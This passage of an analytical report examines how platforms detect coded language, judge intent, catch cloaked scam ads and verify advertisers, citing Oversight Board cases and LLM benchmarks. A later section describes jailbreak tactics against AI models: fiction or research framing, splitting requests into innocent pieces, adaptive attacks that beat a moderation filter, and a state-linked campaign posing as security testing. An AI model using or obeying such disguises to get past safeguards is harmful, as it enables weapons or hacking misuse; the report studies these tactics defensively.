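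A dog whistle is harder to notice because it is an ordinary expression with a second meaning for insiders, often a hateful one. A moderator has to learn that meaning and then decide whether a particular writer intends it, since most people who use the expression may not know the second meaning.

### How codes spread and go out of date

Some people use codes to get past a filter, but codes also show who belongs to a group. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes far-right TikTok accounts that use them for both purposes. People can keep using a code that marks membership even where no filter targets it. *Moderating manipulation* (Mattheis and Kingdon, 2023) explains that extremists also like codes with an innocent meaning, such as numbers, because they can deny the hidden one.

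Even an accurate list of banned words has trouble with coded language. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. Of the 1,401 in-group words that experts confirmed there, 570 contained at least one of seven stock fragments, such as "cel", "pill" and "oid". Members can make a new word in seconds by combining a fragment with something else. A platform that bans only the existing words will miss the next one, but if it bans the fragments, it will also block "cancel", "pillow" and "asteroid".

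Codes also spread among people who only suspect that a filter exists. In *We are going to kill "unalive"*, Dash (2026) suggests that some people may use the word only because they believe a platform punishes plainer ones, and that they don't want to test that belief. In *Algospeak, czyli jak uniknąć bana w social mediach*, a Polish article on avoiding bans, Kasprzak (2026) argues that indiscriminate shadowbans, which reduce a post's audience without notifying its author, push creators to disguise more of what they write. Someone whose post about depression reaches only a few people can't tell whether the filter or the topic was the cause, so "unalive" seems safer next time.

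When a platform bans a coded term, users look for another. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in videos that promote eating disorders. Users first change the spelling of banned terms, then move part of the message into pictures and sounds. For example, images of deer and fawns can romanticise being frail and underfed. A list of banned words would not catch those images, and banning all images of deer would mostly remove wildlife videos.

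Some codes change slowly, however. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai and found 13 types of coded jargon. Most were stable terms that the community recognised, so a moderation team that learned them could keep using that knowledge.

There may also be a limit to how far people can disguise a message and still be understood. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven LLMs on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation disguised to different degrees. Heavier disguise made the messages harder to detect but also harder to understand. All the readers in the experiment were LLMs, so human insiders might understand the messages better. Still, a code can only reach a large audience if people can learn it, and moderators can learn it from the same posts.

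### How human teams learn a new code

First, somebody has to notice the coded language. Often this is a user who reports a post, but it can also be an outside group that monitors one kind of abuse. CyberWell, a nonprofit that tracks antisemitism online, documented the use of "juice" and several emoji to refer to Jews in English and Arabic, and recommended how Meta could handle them.

Researchers can also look for codes in the communities that invent them. De Kock and colleagues gathered 19.4 million posts from Incels and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and used software to pick out 3,050 words per forum whose patterns of use suggested that they mattered to the group. Sociologists who specialise in these groups still had to read ten example posts for each word and judge whether seeing someone use it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that the person belonged to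 the community. They confirmed 1,401 words for Incels and only 399 for Stormfront, so 54% of the Incels candidates and 87% of the Stormfront candidates were false leads.

The next step is to add the code to a lexicon, a list of terms with their possible meanings, and use the lexicon to find more examples. Wan and colleagues began with 23 reviews that people had shared on social media or in the news. They used these and a small pilot study to make a dictionary of 100 coded phrases, then searched about 118,000 Chinese-language reviews for those phrases and checked the matches by hand. They added each new phrase they found to the dictionary and searched again until nothing new turned up, ending with 900 coded reviews. This method works well for codes related to known ones, but it may never find a review whose only code is unlike anything in the dictionary.

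Finally, reviewers have to learn the new meaning. Meta's internal guidelines include possible meanings of common emoji, and the company says it audits its review teams weekly, retrains reviewers regularly and holds sessions where they can ask about the rules. Mattheis and Kingdon want moderation to focus more on the tactics that different kinds of extremists share. A reviewer who understands why a group might use a number as code is more likely to recognize one that isn't on the list yet.

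### Fifteen complaints about a Polish post

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text was a joke about "curtains that hang themselves", with the words "spring cleaning" and a heart above it. Linguists told the Oversight Board that the first phrase was a play on suicide by hanging, and that the second can mean getting rid of unwanted people. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile.

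Eleven users reported the post a total of 12 times, according to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*. Meta's software closed ten of the reports without sending them to a person. The other two went to human reviewers, who both decided the post broke no rule and did not escalate it. Three users then appealed. A human reviewer upheld the decision in one appeal, and software closed the other two. People therefore reviewed three of the 15 complaints, all about suicide and self-injury, and got all three wrong. None of the complaints about hate speech reached a person.

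Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case. It then found that the account already had enough violations to be disabled.

The process failed at several points. Meta's software gave the first hate speech report a low priority because it scored the post as mild and few people had seen it. The software then treated later hate speech reports as duplicates, so that one early score determined how all of them were handled. The Board accepts that a large platform has to group reports, but here grouping discarded useful information. The post had fewer than 50 reactions, so reports from 11 different people were a strong sign that something was wrong.

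The reviewers were also following their instructions. Meta told the Board that the reviewers' decisions matched "a strict application of our internal guidelines", which treated an attack on a flag as an attack on an idea, not on people. Meta later reasoned that an idea cannot hang itself, so the post must have been about transgender people. The Board recommended changing the guidelines and said the software could have used the profile as a signal when ranking the reports.

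A better lexicon would probably not have helped. The Board's experts did not think curtains were a recurring code for transgender people, and the user may have made up the joke for that one post. A reviewer had to put together the flag, the pun and the profile. LLMs can in principle do this, but the case doesn't show how well they would.

### A code that Meta already knew

The monkey emoji shows that knowing a code isn't enough either. Meta's guidelines already listed the emoji as a possible comparison between Black people and monkeys. In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil used it in the caption of a video about young footballers, and an Instagram user in Ireland used it in a comment about looking forward to "glorious fun" in the street. Twelve people reported the first post and 62 reported the second.

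The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) reports that Meta's classifiers detected a Brazilian post and an Irish comment but took no action on either. One classifier decision was wrong, and in the Irish case the classifier could not confidently identify the comment as English. A routing fault then sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese, and human reviewers rejected the complaints about both on appeal. Meta removed both after the Board took up the cases.

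Banning the emoji would have been a poor solution. The Board looked at popular posts containing it and found that most were about actual monkeys or were memes and pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users meant it as an insult, others were commenting on racism, and some who appeared to be Black were joking about themselves. To avoid wrongful removals, Meta's classifiers remove only explicit hateful content, which makes coded insults more likely to stay up.

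Since January 2025, Meta has generally removed hateful content only after a user report or a warning from a trusted partner organisation, even if its software could have found the post first. This works poorly for coded language, because the people in a closed group who understand a hateful post are often the people who like it.

The Board asked Meta to audit the data that trains its classifiers and keep the emoji examples current in every language. Meta replies in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that it generally updates the data daily, using content from user reports. It also plans to include posts that its more advanced AI has acted on. Those posts could help the classifiers quickly learn a code that the advanced AI already recognizes, but the data would still lack any code that the AI misses and nobody reports.

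### How well models read codes

LLMs are clearly better at detecting coded language than older tools. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, dated between October 2025 and May 2026. Two people labeled each post as coded or not, and about 45% were coded. The researchers trained two conventional classifiers and never put posts collected with the same keyword in both the training and test sets, which roughly imitates the arrival of a new code. The classifiers were right about 68% of the time, compared with about 55% for always answering "not coded".

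The LLMs scored between 79% and 82% when given only four examples. The researchers then added a guide to 11 ways of hiding meaning, such as changing a spelling, using a word that sounds similar or giving an existing sign a new meaning. Because the guide explained methods instead of listing every code, it should go out of date more slowly than a lexicon. They also tried the guide, unchanged, on 800 of the Chinese restaurant and business reviews.

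| Share of posts judged correctly | English, no guide | English, with guide | Chinese, no guide | Chinese, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

Without the guide, two of the three models scored only slightly above the 51% they would have got on the Chinese set by always answering "not coded". One of them was DeepSeek V4, which comes from a Chinese company, so a model can evidently read a language and still miss its puns. The guide helped most where the models were weakest, which suggests that part of the problem was a lack of information about what to look for.

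When GPT-5.4 had to mark the coded phrases themselves, the guide raised the share it found from 48% to 62% but lowered the share of its marks that were correct from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues say the method suits a first screening and should not remove posts on its own.

This matters more on a real platform, where codes are much rarer than in a test. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews and found that 19 of them, or 0.35%, used coded language, compared with about 12% in their full test set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews in that test set, and 67% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews. At that rate, in 100,000 ordinary reviews it would find 322 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 5,900 others, making about one flag in 20 correct. The real figure might be better, since some of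 the uncoded reviews in the test resembled coded ones, but human reviewers would still have a lot to check.

Most of these tests also start from already known codes. Firoozfar and colleagues found many of their posts by searching for known terms. The posts were recent, but a term like "unalive" is an old code even when it appears in a post from 2026.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at changes in language by taking 341 sentences and replacing one word in each with a newer word of the same meaning. A model that understood both words should have given the same answer about whether each version was hateful. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer in about 9% of cases, and six of the 20 models tested did so in more than 10%. In a separate test on Reddit posts, GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for posts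 from 2022. The researchers suspect that models rely too much on older meanings. "Gammon", for example, meant ham long before it became a British political insult.

*HALTT* (2026) notes that earlier research found the same weakness in classifiers, whose results drop sharply on posts written long before or after their training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four standard hate speech tests and found that a high rank there did not predict a high rank on the tests of changing language. The models in that study are old, and newer ones would probably do better, but a good score on a fixed test would still be weak evidence that they can keep up with changing language.

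The most encouraging result for AI comes from de Kock and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, to define words from the two extremist forums, and experts judged the answers. The model defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word. Without such help, it could make serious mistakes, such as translating a slang word for suicide as forming romantic relationships.

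A model can therefore work out many codes in the time it takes to read ten posts, without months of collecting labels. But the researchers had already picked the words and found the examples. On an ordinary platform, a person or program still has to notice that a familiar word has taken on a new meaning, and most posts containing it may still use the old one. When models had to distinguish in-group language from ordinary words, the example posts also made them more likely to mislabel ordinary words as in-group language. AI seems to speed up interpreting a code much more than noticing it.

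Understanding a code is different from judging its harm. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (2026), Agarwal and Falade studied what they call toxic algospeak, coded language that conveys harm while avoiding detection. They started with 721,236 Reddit climate discussions and selected 13,780 posts that scored at least 0.60 on a measure of evasion. They compared an LLM's judgements of harm with expert consensus, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 and a correlation of 0.66.

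Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two sides agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.73 means they agreed on about 87% of cases, which is good agreement. The correlation of 0.66 is more modest. It means that differences in one set of ratings account for about 44% of the differences in the other.

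These figures support using an LLM to judge posts that a system has already identified as evasive. They don't show how many evasive posts the system missed, because a post with an unfamiliar code could score below 0.60 and never enter the sample. They also come from one topic on one platform. Agarwal and Falade report a correlation of 0.991 with a hate speech baseline, but that is weak evidence of how well the approach handles unfamiliar codes. They also found that only experts could detect misused scientific jargon, whereas general readers could recognise euphemisms, so a platform may need climate scientists for some codes and only attentive users for others.

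### Meta's claim and the Board's warning

Meta says its newer systems understand code words and slang, and gives the fake sporting goods shop as an example. Catching the shop was useful, but the example doesn't include a code word.

The Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, base their warning about coded language on experience and give no figures for it. The Board has seen Meta miss codes, but LLMs played no part in the emoji cases, and the recorded mistakes in the Polish case came from human reviewers and the software that ranked reports. Just Security, a law and policy site, criticized the Board for acknowledging extremists' coded tactics in a case about the Kolovrat symbol but not pressing Meta to prepare for them.

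The research gives some support to both Meta and the co-chairs. A model can learn a code quickly from a few examples, as Meta says, and probably faster than a company can retrain thousands of reviewers. But models without such examples miss many codes, as the co-chairs say, and the Chinese results suggest that Meta's wide language coverage may be much weaker for slang than for ordinary sentences.

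Meta's way of testing could hide the problem, because it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, who may not know a code either. Three reviewers cleared the Polish post. If Meta had used their decisions as the correct answers, a model that understood the joke would have scored worse for it.

### The cost to people with nothing to hide

Harm reduction means helping people who use drugs avoid injury and death, for example by warning them about a dangerous batch of pills. A useful warning has to name the pills, often by the nickname that buyers know. A filter may have trouble telling such a warning from an advertisement.

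TalkingDrugs' *Algospeak and the Harm Reduction Consequences of Content Moderation* reports that the drug education channels PsychedSubstance and The Drug Classroom lost views and advertising income after YouTube changed its algorithm. The change followed advertisers' complaints about extremist content, not drug education. YouTube has deleted other harm-reduction channels. Reviewers in another country may also remove drug content that is legal where the author lives. These are individual examples, and nobody seems to have counted how many warnings failed to reach the people who needed them.

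Better detection of codes could make this worse. A drug educator who has switched to emoji to stay visible would lose that protection once the platform learned what the emoji meant. Firoozfar and colleagues note that their method identifies how a writer has hidden a meaning but not why, and that vulnerable people use the same techniques to protect themselves. They suggest that separate models or human reviewers should judge the writer's purpose and the possible harm. De Kock and colleagues note that even extremist slang can appear in harmless conversation.

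Regional speech can look like coded language. Wan and colleagues' annotators had trouble telling it from deliberate disguise, and at first considered an ordinary Beijing dialect expression a possible code. Native speakers had time to discuss the expression and correct the label, but an automatic filter might have treated everyone who used it as evasive.

Wrongful removals also make codes less useful to moderators by pushing harmless people to adopt them. Suppose 50 dealers and 50 other people use a nickname for a drug. Half of the people who use it are dealers, so it is a fairly good clue. If clumsy filtering then pushes another 900 ordinary users to adopt the nickname, only 5% of the people using it are dealers.

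### A test that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the time between a code's first use and its reliable detection. For each code, investigators would find the first post that used it in its new sense, and then the date from which the system met a fixed standard. The standard might be to catch 80% of new harmful posts containing the code while flagging no more than 1% of harmless posts with the same expression. Without the limit on harmless posts, a system could score well by banning the expression on the first day.

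The results would also have to include codes that the system never learned. Suppose an AI system takes four days to learn a typical code but never learns 30 out of 100 codes, while a human team takes 20 days and misses only five. The AI would look five times as fast if the comparison left out the failures. Counting views as well as days would help, since a slow response matters less if hardly anybody has seen the posts.

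Investigators can usually identify the first use of a code only after they know its meaning and can search old posts for it. Because the system's own flags can't reveal the codes it has missed, they would need a list of codes from other sources, such as outside groups, regional specialists and random samples of posts that people have read closely.

Researchers could try this on a small scale with the dated forum posts that de Kock and colleagues collected, which run to November 2024. They could choose a model whose training ended before a coded word appeared, show it the posts in order, and record when it first picked out the word and defined it correctly. Having the model find the word on its own would test whether it can notice a code as well as interpret one.

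Those forums are mostly in English, so a full test would need a platform's own posts, with the AI and a human team working on the same codes at the same time. The platform should report results for each language separately. If detection took five days in English and four months in Amharic, the company would know to hire Amharic specialists.

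## Can harmful intent be judged from the content alone?

A moderator can understand the content of a post and still not know why somebody posted it. Two people might upload the same footage of a violent robbery, one to find witnesses and the other to laugh at the victims. A rule that ignored their purposes would remove both videos. Platforms therefore make exceptions, and people who want to post forbidden material try to make it look as if it qualifies for one.

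### Why rules have exceptions

In 2016 Facebook removed "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack, and drew criticism from around the world. Meta responded with a newsworthiness exception. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* says the company can leave up a post that breaks a rule if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. For example, when Colombian news outlets shared a video of alleged police brutality with a slur audible in the background, Meta kept it up but added a warning screen and limited it to adults.

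Satire causes similar trouble because it often repeats what it mocks. Meta's *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people* (2021) concerns a meme in which Turkey has to choose between calling the Armenian genocide a lie and saying the victims deserved it. Meta removed the meme as hate speech. The Oversight Board overturned the decision and asked Meta to publish its satire exception, which users could not read at the time.

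Propagandists can use these exceptions too. In *The Management of Terrorist Content*, Ayad (2019) found al-Qaeda strategy books on Facebook pages labelled "educational", a category that both Facebook and YouTube generally spared. All the material in that study had been online for more than two years. In 2020, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), the research group where Ayad works, tracked 288 Facebook accounts linked to an Islamic State network. MyJoyOnline reports that the network mixed its own material with recorded television news and the BBC News theme music. In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, Ayad (2026) describes a more recent example of the tactic, a Telegram channel with over 287,000 subscribers that presents official Islamic State news as "objective" reporting.

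Platforms can't reliably judge intent by requiring people to state their purpose, because honest people often don't think to do so. Newspapers seldom announce that they are reporting the news, and propagandists have every reason to claim that they are. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for removing posts about dangerous organisations by default when users had not made clear that they meant to report on them. In the case it was considering, two reviewers had wrongly decided that news about the Taliban broke the rules.

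### How reviewers test an exception

YouTube publishes a fairly detailed test for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic videos. A reviewer first decides whether the video breaks a rule, then whether it contains enough context to stay up. Robbery footage is more likely to qualify if the video explains when and where the crime happened and what the video is for, and less likely if it has laughing emoji on top. Naidu (2025) reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that the company expanded these criteria across several policies in December 2025.

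The test also covers where the context appears. For subjects such as hate speech, suicide and violent groups, YouTube requires it in the picture or sound, because another website can embed a video without its description. The likely effect on a viewer therefore matters more than the label the uploader chose. A "Don't try this at home" warning may not be enough to keep a video of a dangerous stunt on the site unless the video also explains the danger. Under YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy*, a nude scene from a medical procedure may no longer be allowed once somebody cuts it out of context.

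An exception for content that includes context is harder to abuse when the required context works against the purpose the rule forbids. Anyone can add a date and a place to a propaganda video without weakening it. Adding a narrator who explains why the group it promotes is wrong would meet YouTube's requirement, but it would also undermine the propaganda.

YouTube may refuse to make an exception for some material whatever the context, including instructions for building a bomb to hurt people and unmodified copies of terrorist propaganda. Bomb-making instructions would work just as well if a chemistry teacher had posted them, so a reviewer doesn't need to know who did.

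It is harder to write a test for satire. Meta consulted academics, journalists and comedians, who said that "intent is key" but difficult to assess. They suggested looking at the target of the joke, since true satire does not "punch down", and at whether the post has any meaning beyond the insult. Meta planned to give this test to its regional and escalation teams, but said it could not immediately extend it to ordinary moderators because that would take time and require more escalations.

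Newsworthiness decisions are rarer still. Meta documented 44 between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. Six applied to more than one post, but 44 decisions a year can't cover the borderline posts on services as large as Facebook and Instagram. An LLM moderator could apply a written test to many more of them, but it would need enough context. In a case from Argentina, the Oversight Board found that a reviewer had judged one image from a poem spread over several, and could hardly have known that the poet was reclaiming the slurs in it. A model given only that image would have had the same difficulty.

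Reviewers can also check the account behind the post. An unfamiliar news page looks less genuine if the same people run several others with the same videos. Ayad found Islamic State supporters who named their backup accounts in their profiles, and WhatsApp groups that shared administrators. A platform that removes only the offending posts leaves these connections in place. *The Propaganda Pipeline* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2020) reports that Facebook took down 62 core accounts in one network while 28 identical ones remained.

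Checking the account is in some tension with treating everyone equally. YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* promises the same enforcement whoever is speaking, and its test for such content ignores channel descriptions. Meta considers the speaker as one factor but doesn't presume that anyone's speech is newsworthy. A platform can reconcile the two by looking at what an account has done and ignoring how important its owner is. It would give a famous broadcaster no special treatment, but it would look more closely at a page with six copies of the same terrorist video.

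### When the reviewer sees a different page

In advertising, a platform can correctly assess all the content it is shown and still miss a scam. A scammer who uses cloaking sets up a website to show a harmless page to the platform's review system and a fraudulent one to real users. Meta (2026) sued an advertiser in Vietnam that it accuses of cloaking. The advertisements offered large discounts on brands such as Longchamp to anyone who completed a survey. People who clicked on them gave their card details for goods that never arrived, and then found recurring charges on their cards.

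Suppose an honest shop and a cloaked scam both show the reviewer the same page of handbags. A reviewer who has only that page, whether a person or an AI model, must treat them alike, and will either block the shop or approve the scam. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because nothing on the page distinguishes the two, so the platform needs other evidence to tell them apart.

A moderation system can visit the website again while appearing to be an ordinary customer. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) describes an early system that compared the page shown to users with the page shown to search engines' crawlers. One advertisement that appeared in searches for "essay writing" led the crawlers to a page about a hotel.

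If each visit has a probability *p* of reaching the fraudulent page, the chance that at least one of *n* independent visits will reach it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each visit has a 20% chance of being shown the fraud, ten visits will find it 89% of the time. But if the scammer can recognise every visit from the platform, that chance is zero, so repeat visits help only if some of them look like they come from ordinary users. Honest websites also show different pages to different people, for instance by language or country, so a mismatch between visits is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud.

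Some scammers change the advertisement itself. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes advertisers who get an advertisement approved for something like running shoes, then replace it with a fake endorsement from a politician, with a link to a cryptocurrency scam. They may soon switch back, so a reviewer following up a victim's complaint sees the original shoe advertisement. The platform can do more about this because the advertisement is on its own system. It could save every version and show the reviewer the one the victim saw.

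### Checking the advertiser

In the cases it took to court, Meta also suspended payment methods, disabled related accounts and blocked the scammers' web domains. These measures can stop the next advertisement before anyone reads it.

They work poorly if a banned advertiser can simply sign up again. Reuters (2025), which obtained internal Meta documents, reports that most advertisers needed only a user account, which anyone could open with an email address or phone number and a name and birth date that Meta might never check. An internal Meta analysis from 2022 concluded that seven in ten newly active advertisers were pushing scams, illegal goods or shoddy products. Meta says it disables many such accounts quickly, some on the day they appear.

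Advertiser verification means checking an advertiser's identity before running their advertisements. In Meta's tests in places that had made it compulsory, such as Taiwan and Singapore, scam advertisements fell immediately by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports drops of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it also introduced fines, a reporting portal and its own AI system for scanning advertisements, so verification doesn't account for the whole decline. The 29% is probably a better guide to the effect of verification alone, though it is the top of the range for an immediate effect, and the long-run effect may differ.

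Some of the fraud also moved to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere. Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the harm would move with them. Reuters reports that Meta had estimated the cost of verifying all advertisers at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and chose to verify them only where the law required it. Meta denies stalling regulators and calls verification "not a silver bullet". In March, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. It expects the rest to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

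Verified accounts can also be used to hide harmful intent. The reporter Horwitz (2025) tested this by advertising an impossible return of 10% a week. In an early test without an agency, Meta's systems shut down the flagged advertisements immediately. Horwitz then paid resellers $30 or less each, plus a commission, for access to accounts connected to Meta's large Chinese agency partners. Meta removed such partners' advertisements only after a human review. The new advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. They could not run in Taiwan or Singapore, which have strict verification laws.

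This was one reporter's experiment, but other evidence shows the same problem. In an article on Meta's Chinese advertising business, Fortune (2025) cites Reuters' finding that over 75% of harmful advertising spending came from accounts with partner protections. Dekker, who collected 52,000 advertisements over 24 days, found people renting and reselling verified Google accounts. Meta has sent legal warnings to eight former business partners, some of whom rented out trusted accounts. If a platform checks trusted accounts less strictly, scammers will pay to use them.

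Even good evidence about an account makes little difference if the platform doesn't act on it. According to Horwitz and Tham, internal documents showed that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If fraud was likely but below that threshold, Meta charged the advertiser higher prices as a deterrent. Meta says the documents give a selective view. A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans as well as Meta's revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons led Meta to choose 95%.

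### Fiction, research and harmless fragments

People who want dangerous help from an AI model disguise their requests in similar ways. They may present a request as part of a novel or a research project, or split it into questions that each look innocent. The model usually cannot check whether the novel or project exists.

An AI safeguard can check the answer before the user receives it, much as a platform can check the page an advertisement links to. A user may disguise a request as fiction, but working instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in a character's dialogue as in a manual. The safeguard can therefore judge the answer's likely effect without having to determine the user's purpose.

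*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much content filters help against disguised requests. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether such requests could fool the model itself. This one added filters before and after the model, as many real products do. The researchers collected 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then disguised the harmful prompts using several published methods and tried them on seven models with six filters.

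The filters caught far more than the earlier studies suggest. At least one filter could detect nearly every type of disguise. The best practical filter was o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. For every combination of disguise and model, it missed at most 9% of the disguised prompts at both stages. Some other filters missed most of the prompts in certain tests.

But the filters also flagged innocent requests. The researchers measured this on prompts without any disguise:

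| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every prompt, so its perfect score on harmful prompts doesn't show that it can tell them from harmless ones. Its results also weaken the finding that at least one filter could detect nearly every disguise, although o3's results support that finding too. A company that ran all six filters and blocked whatever any of them flagged would block every prompt, including the harmless ones.

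The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones. One asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had developed over recent decades, and another for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party. The rates are therefore much higher than in everyday use, where most requests are about things like recipes or spreadsheets. But historians and novelists often ask about violence, so the rates in the table may be fairly realistic for them.

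The researchers also tested whether one attacking program could adapt to OpenAI's moderation tool. When the program did not take the filter into account, 28% of its attempts succeeded. When it was told whether the filter had blocked an answer and could try again, 88% succeeded, compared with 98% with no filter. It needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still make attacks take more effort, but the extra effort in this test was small. The result comes from one filter and one small model, and all the systems in the study are now old, so today's rates may be quite different.

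### Following a conversation and an account

Someone who needs several attempts to evade a filter leaves a record of the failed ones. A filter that judges each message separately does not use that record, and trust-and-safety teams would want AI developers to use it.

Meta's example of the stolen account, where no single change looked suspicious, shows why a record can help. The strength of a clue depends on how much more common it is in thefts than in ordinary use. If the clues are unrelated, their strengths multiply:

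odds of theft after the clues = odds before × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × strength of clue 3

A clue that is weak alone can be useful in combination with others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one login in 10,000 is a theft. A new location appears in 90% of thefts and 5% of ordinary logins, so it is 18 times as common in thefts. A password change appears in 80% and 1%, so it is 80 times as common, and profile edits appear in 50% and 2%, so they are 25 times as common. The password change, the strongest clue, raises the probability of theft to less than 1% by itself. If the clues are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 36,000, which raises the probability to about 78%. Real clues often overlap, though, since somebody who gets a new phone on holiday may change a password the same day.

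Account theft is an easier problem than harmful intent, though, because the owner of a stolen account will usually complain. Meta can then find out whether its guess was right and improve the system. A person who asks a chatbot about toxic chemicals, laboratory equipment and suppliers in one week may be planning a crime or studying for a degree. Often nobody finds out which, so the developer has few confirmed cases to learn from.

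Some safeguards already assess more than single messages. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, was trained on conversations and records of AI agents at work as well as separate prompts. About half of the training examples listed by format are conversations. ServiceNow reports that the model outperforms other freely available safeguards, particularly on tasks with many steps. However, its training data is entirely artificial and was limited to sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. A safeguard that checks one conversation at a time can detect a gradual change of subject, but not a request spread over several accounts.

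Finding harmful intent that the content doesn't show requires an investigation. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on hackers it linked to the Chinese state, who had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. They told the model it was doing defensive tests for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic traced the operation and banned the accounts. OpenAI's reports on the networks it has banned come from the same kind of investigation.

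These reports show that investigating accounts can uncover misuse that isn't apparent from single messages. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because a company can report only the operations it discovers. The companies also don't report how many innocent customers looked equally suspicious, which a developer would need to know before letting software make such decisions by itself.

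Suspending accounts after repeated blocks makes evasion harder. If a filter blocks 70% of someone's harmful attempts, they have an 83% chance of getting at least one of five past it. If a second block suspends the account, that chance falls to 51%, and they need a new account to continue after a suspension. The rule works best when new accounts are hard to get.

Now suppose a historian asks 20 harmless questions about bombings. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of such questions, the historian has a 26% chance of being blocked at least twice and suspended. At o3's rate of 14%, the chance is 79%. Counting past blocks makes a good filter more useful, but if the filter often flags harmless questions, innocent users can lose their accounts instead of just having a few questions blocked.

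### Privacy, association and honest researchers

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. The developer has to process those messages to answer them, but keeping them for months to look for patterns is a further intrusion. Messaging services offer some partial remedies. WhatsApp uses behavioural signals to warn users about suspicious attempts to link their account to another device. On Messenger, Meta asks users whether they want to share recent messages for an AI scam check. An AI developer could delete the conversations and keep only a record of serious flags, with an expiry date, but a user who wants to challenge a flag may then have no conversation to point to.

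Links between accounts can also incriminate the wrong people, because families share bank cards and students share internet connections. Ayad and other researchers at ISD found supporters of the Islamic State by searching for keywords and then mapping who engaged with the posts. That is sensible for research, but a platform that banned everyone on the map might also ban journalists and researchers who follow these accounts for work.

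A platform can respond more gently when the evidence is weak. Facebook is testing alerts for friend requests from people with few mutual friends or a profile in another country. Many immigrants' relatives fit that description. A warning would barely inconvenience them, whereas an automatic ban would cut them off from their family. An AI developer could similarly respond to a weak pattern with a more cautious answer or a closer check, and reserve suspensions and any referral to the police for cases with much stronger evidence.

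A cautious answer may be useless to honest researchers. Someone who develops vaccines or tests a hospital's computer security may need the details a safeguard is supposed to block. Under verified access, an AI developer checks who these users are and what they work on, then relaxes some restrictions for them. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, for example, allow exemptions for vetted users.

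Experience with advertisers suggests that such a scheme needs more than an identity check, which establishes a name but not a purpose. Horwitz needed only a small fee to get into a protected account. A developer should therefore tie access to named people and a particular field, so that a vaccine researcher doesn't also get help with hacking. It should also keep monitoring these accounts, since a stolen or rented one would be more dangerous than an ordinary account. Meta's partner program instead made advertisements from trusted accounts harder to remove.

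Verification would also favour people at well-known institutions. A security researcher who works alone or at a little-known university may have an equally good reason to ask but much more trouble proving it. Developers could accept references from established researchers or examples of earlier work. Most novelists would not need to apply, because a murder mystery can be convincing without a working recipe for the poison.

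## Altered images, audio and video

Platforms can recognise a banned image or video without judging anyone's intent, as long as someone has already identified it. Hash matching does this very reliably for unaltered copies. Catching altered copies without also flagging innocent files is harder.

### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

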